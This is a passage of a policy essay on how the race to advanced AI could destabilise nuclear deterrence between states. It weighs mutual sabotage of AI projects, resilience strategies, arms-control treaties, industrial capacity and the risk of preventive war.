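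Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of dominance. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could overpower rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would neutralize those weapons too, ending deterrence. A rival could not be sure in advance which kind it would face.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious steps a rival could take against an AI project. The rival would start by spying on the project and might then secretly interfere with it so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centres or their power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

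Sabotage is much easier than a disarming first strike because the rival only needs to delay the project, and each year of delay adds a year to *L*. The leader would also struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, to build them far from cities, and to explain what would provoke an attack. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Perhaps an AI could carry them out and report only whether a project complied.

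Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. In his view, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might also be able to block the attack.

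Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence became more stable because each side had a secure second strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first, in response to evidence that may be ambiguous. He expects the two governments to watch each other so anxiously that one might act on a mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe each other's AI progress reliably, which is harder than its supporters acknowledge. Satellite images can easily reveal a data centre, but not a better training method used inside it. A rival might therefore attack a project that was failing and ignore one that was about to succeed.

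The threat also has to be believable. According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer conceding some AI development to fighting China. The threat would fail if Washington thought Beijing was bluffing, or if Washington valued the lead enough to risk war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM needs no dramatic change of policy. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers already prepare attacks on important computer systems. This makes the lower rungs of the ladder plausible. But those actions are also the most likely to cause only a short delay, so a rival that feared for its deterrent would soon have to consider the higher rungs.

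Game theory gives some support to both sides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but in the basic model each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding the possibility of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive attack makes the competition less stable. So governments may drift into sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, and it may still be unsafe.

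### Preparing to ride it out

An alternative is to make an attack on AI, or with AI, less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for the United States. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and keep the ability to respond.

Under Rideout, the United States would make its data centres, power supplies and other AI infrastructure more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking them. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid a disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

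Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. He would add a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two governments trust each other too little for the promise to be enough on its own, so he combines it with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and strong protection of essential services. His plan relies on AI improving unevenly over many years, with no single moment when one country can dominate. A sudden jump in capability would put the plan under much more strain.

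Resilience could make an accidental war over AI less likely. But if the United States has the lead, hardening its AI infrastructure takes away one of China's ways of slowing American progress, and China could see this as protection for a bid to dominate. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centres vulnerable. Rideout would reassure China more if it came with limits on the weapons that most threaten China's deterrent. Not every state could copy Rideout, because a country with a small economy cannot easily duplicate its infrastructure and prepare for weapons that do not yet exist.

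### Could treaties buy time?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a prisoner's dilemma to describe why two states may race even though both would be better off if neither did. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they doubt that the real situation is this favourable to racing.

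With the same numbers, even imperfect inspections could deter cheating. Suppose a state cheats on an agreement and its rival has a chance *q* of noticing in time to race too. The cheating state expects *4(1 − q) + 2q* points, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if *q* is more than one half. The state that keeps its word could still end up with nothing, though, so it may demand a much higher chance of detection than that.

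AI is hard to inspect because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, think effective inspections would expose too many economic and military secrets. They want leading states and companies to agree instead on standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, is more hopeful about counting advanced chips, because few companies make them and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second.

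States could protect nuclear deterrence by limiting hardware rather than AI, since interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones are easier to count than algorithms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by restricting each superpower to a small missile defence, so that neither could hope to block retaliation. It took two and a half years to negotiate and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Such limits can therefore work for decades, but a state can leave when it sees an advantage in doing so.

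Arms control was in poor condition by 2026. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the offer a good idea, but when the treaty expired in February 2026 he rejected an extension and called for a new and better agreement. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

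That understanding isn't backed by inspections or data exchanges. Either country could exceed the old limits by taking warheads out of storage, without building new missiles. Each now has to rely more on its own intelligence, and American intelligence was wrong at the time of the bomber and missile gaps. The United States also wants China to accept limits, but China has refused, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

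### The best AI and the most factories

No country clearly leads in both AI and manufacturing. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes the United States as the global leader in the most advanced AI. China leads in almost everything a factory needs. The figures below come from Epoch AI, the World Bank, the International Federation of Robotics and the World Steel Association. All are for 2024 except Epoch's, which are for early 2025 and cover only the AI supercomputers it could identify.

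| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputing power | about 75% | about 15% |
| Share of world manufacturing output | about 17% | about 28% |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |
| Steel produced | about 80 million tonnes | about 1,000 million tonnes |

China also builds more than half of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage, while the United States builds far less than 1 per cent. These figures suggest that China could build launchers, decoys and silos faster than the United States could build the systems to find and destroy them, unless AI transformed American industry first. But the figures do not measure missile production, and the United States could buy steel and ships from allies such as Japan and South Korea.

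Some writers expect an industrial explosion, which might close this gap or widen it. China already has the larger base of robots. Fearon thinks the state that makes its arms industry much more efficient may gain the most militarily from AI, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on the AI. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies make the discoveries, then put them to better use. In that case, the state that could threaten others' deterrents might not be the one with the best AI.

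### China's head start

China began adapting before the current AI boom. SIPRI estimated that China had 350 warheads in January 2022, 410 in 2023, 500 in 2024, 600 in 2025 and 620 in January 2026, so growth seems to have slowed sharply. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding about 95 a year. In late 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos.

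Analysts disagree about why China is doing this. Some, including the political scientists Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan, emphasise China's fear that American missile defences and accurate weapons could leave it unable to retaliate. Many American officials suspect that China also wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, and perhaps to coerce its neighbours. Others point to President Xi's desire for great-power status. China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum it needs for security and will never use them first.

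All of these motives may have played a part, and China's new silos fit more than one of them. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would use 640, over a third of those the United States has deployed. The silos therefore make a disarming strike harder, whatever China intended. They also give American planners a reason to ask for more warheads, which could convince China that it was right to build the silos.

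### Russia and the smaller states

Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China but much less ability to replace or improve them. It produces under 2 per cent of the world's manufactured goods. Its newest missile submarine, the Knyaz Pozharsky, took about eight and a half years from keel laying to entering service in 2025. Its new heavy missile, Sarmat, has also had delays and failed tests. In a short contest, Russia could disperse launchers, send more submarines to sea and load stored warheads. In a longer one, it would probably need Chinese technology, or would have to rely on unusual weapons and more dangerous launch procedures. It could remain a deadly opponent, but those procedures could make it more likely to start a war by mistake.

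Britain and France would find it hard to add submarines quickly. Britain expects the first submarine of its next class in the early 2030s, though in an emergency it might send a second boat to sea for a while. Both countries are American allies, so an American lead would threaten them much less than a Chinese or Russian one. India would worry most about a Chinese lead.

Pakistan and North Korea have fewer weapons to lose, but some of their best responses are cheap. They can move launchers more often, build tunnels and decoys, and fit stored warheads to missiles before an attack. This last step would mean departing from their safest peacetime practices. North Korea's deterrent depends on a few missiles surviving, and it has less territory to hide them in than Russia or China. A state leading in AI and industry that was willing to spend heavily might threaten North Korea's deterrent years before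 any state could threaten Russia's or China's.

### When only the belief arrives

A state may act on a threat that does not exist. Suppose its leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will leave them without a deterrent, an outcome they rate as a loss of 10. Sabotage would stop the project but carries a 10 per cent chance of a war they rate as a loss of 20. Waiting has an expected loss of 3 and sabotage an expected loss of 2, so they choose sabotage. If the project could never have removed their deterrent, they have accepted a 10 per cent risk of war to prevent something that would not have happened.

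RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that imagined a contest over advanced AI. Players' beliefs about the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered measures that might destabilise relations with China. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. A real government would want the same, but its rival would closely guard the information needed to make that judgement.

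Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when a leading state cannot convincingly promise not to dominate the others. Such promises are hard to believe because the state might get new leaders, or change its mind once it was strong enough to break its word. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the danger to be greatest while nobody knows how close anyone is to advanced AI, so she thinks faster and more open progress could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because competition already encourages companies and governments to neglect safety, and he doubts that a race would stay open.

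There was little sign of panic when Mazarr wrote. Most accounts he had seen suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect to fall disastrously behind. American officials believed they were ahead and would stay there. Those beliefs make a preventive attack unlikely, but one impressive demonstration, or even a false report of one, could change them.

Fearon also thinks a planned attack is unlikely, because a leader would see too much risk and too little gain. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. If a state had prepared for an imaginary threat by delegating launch authority or keeping its missiles ready to fire, those arrangements would still be in place during such a crisis.
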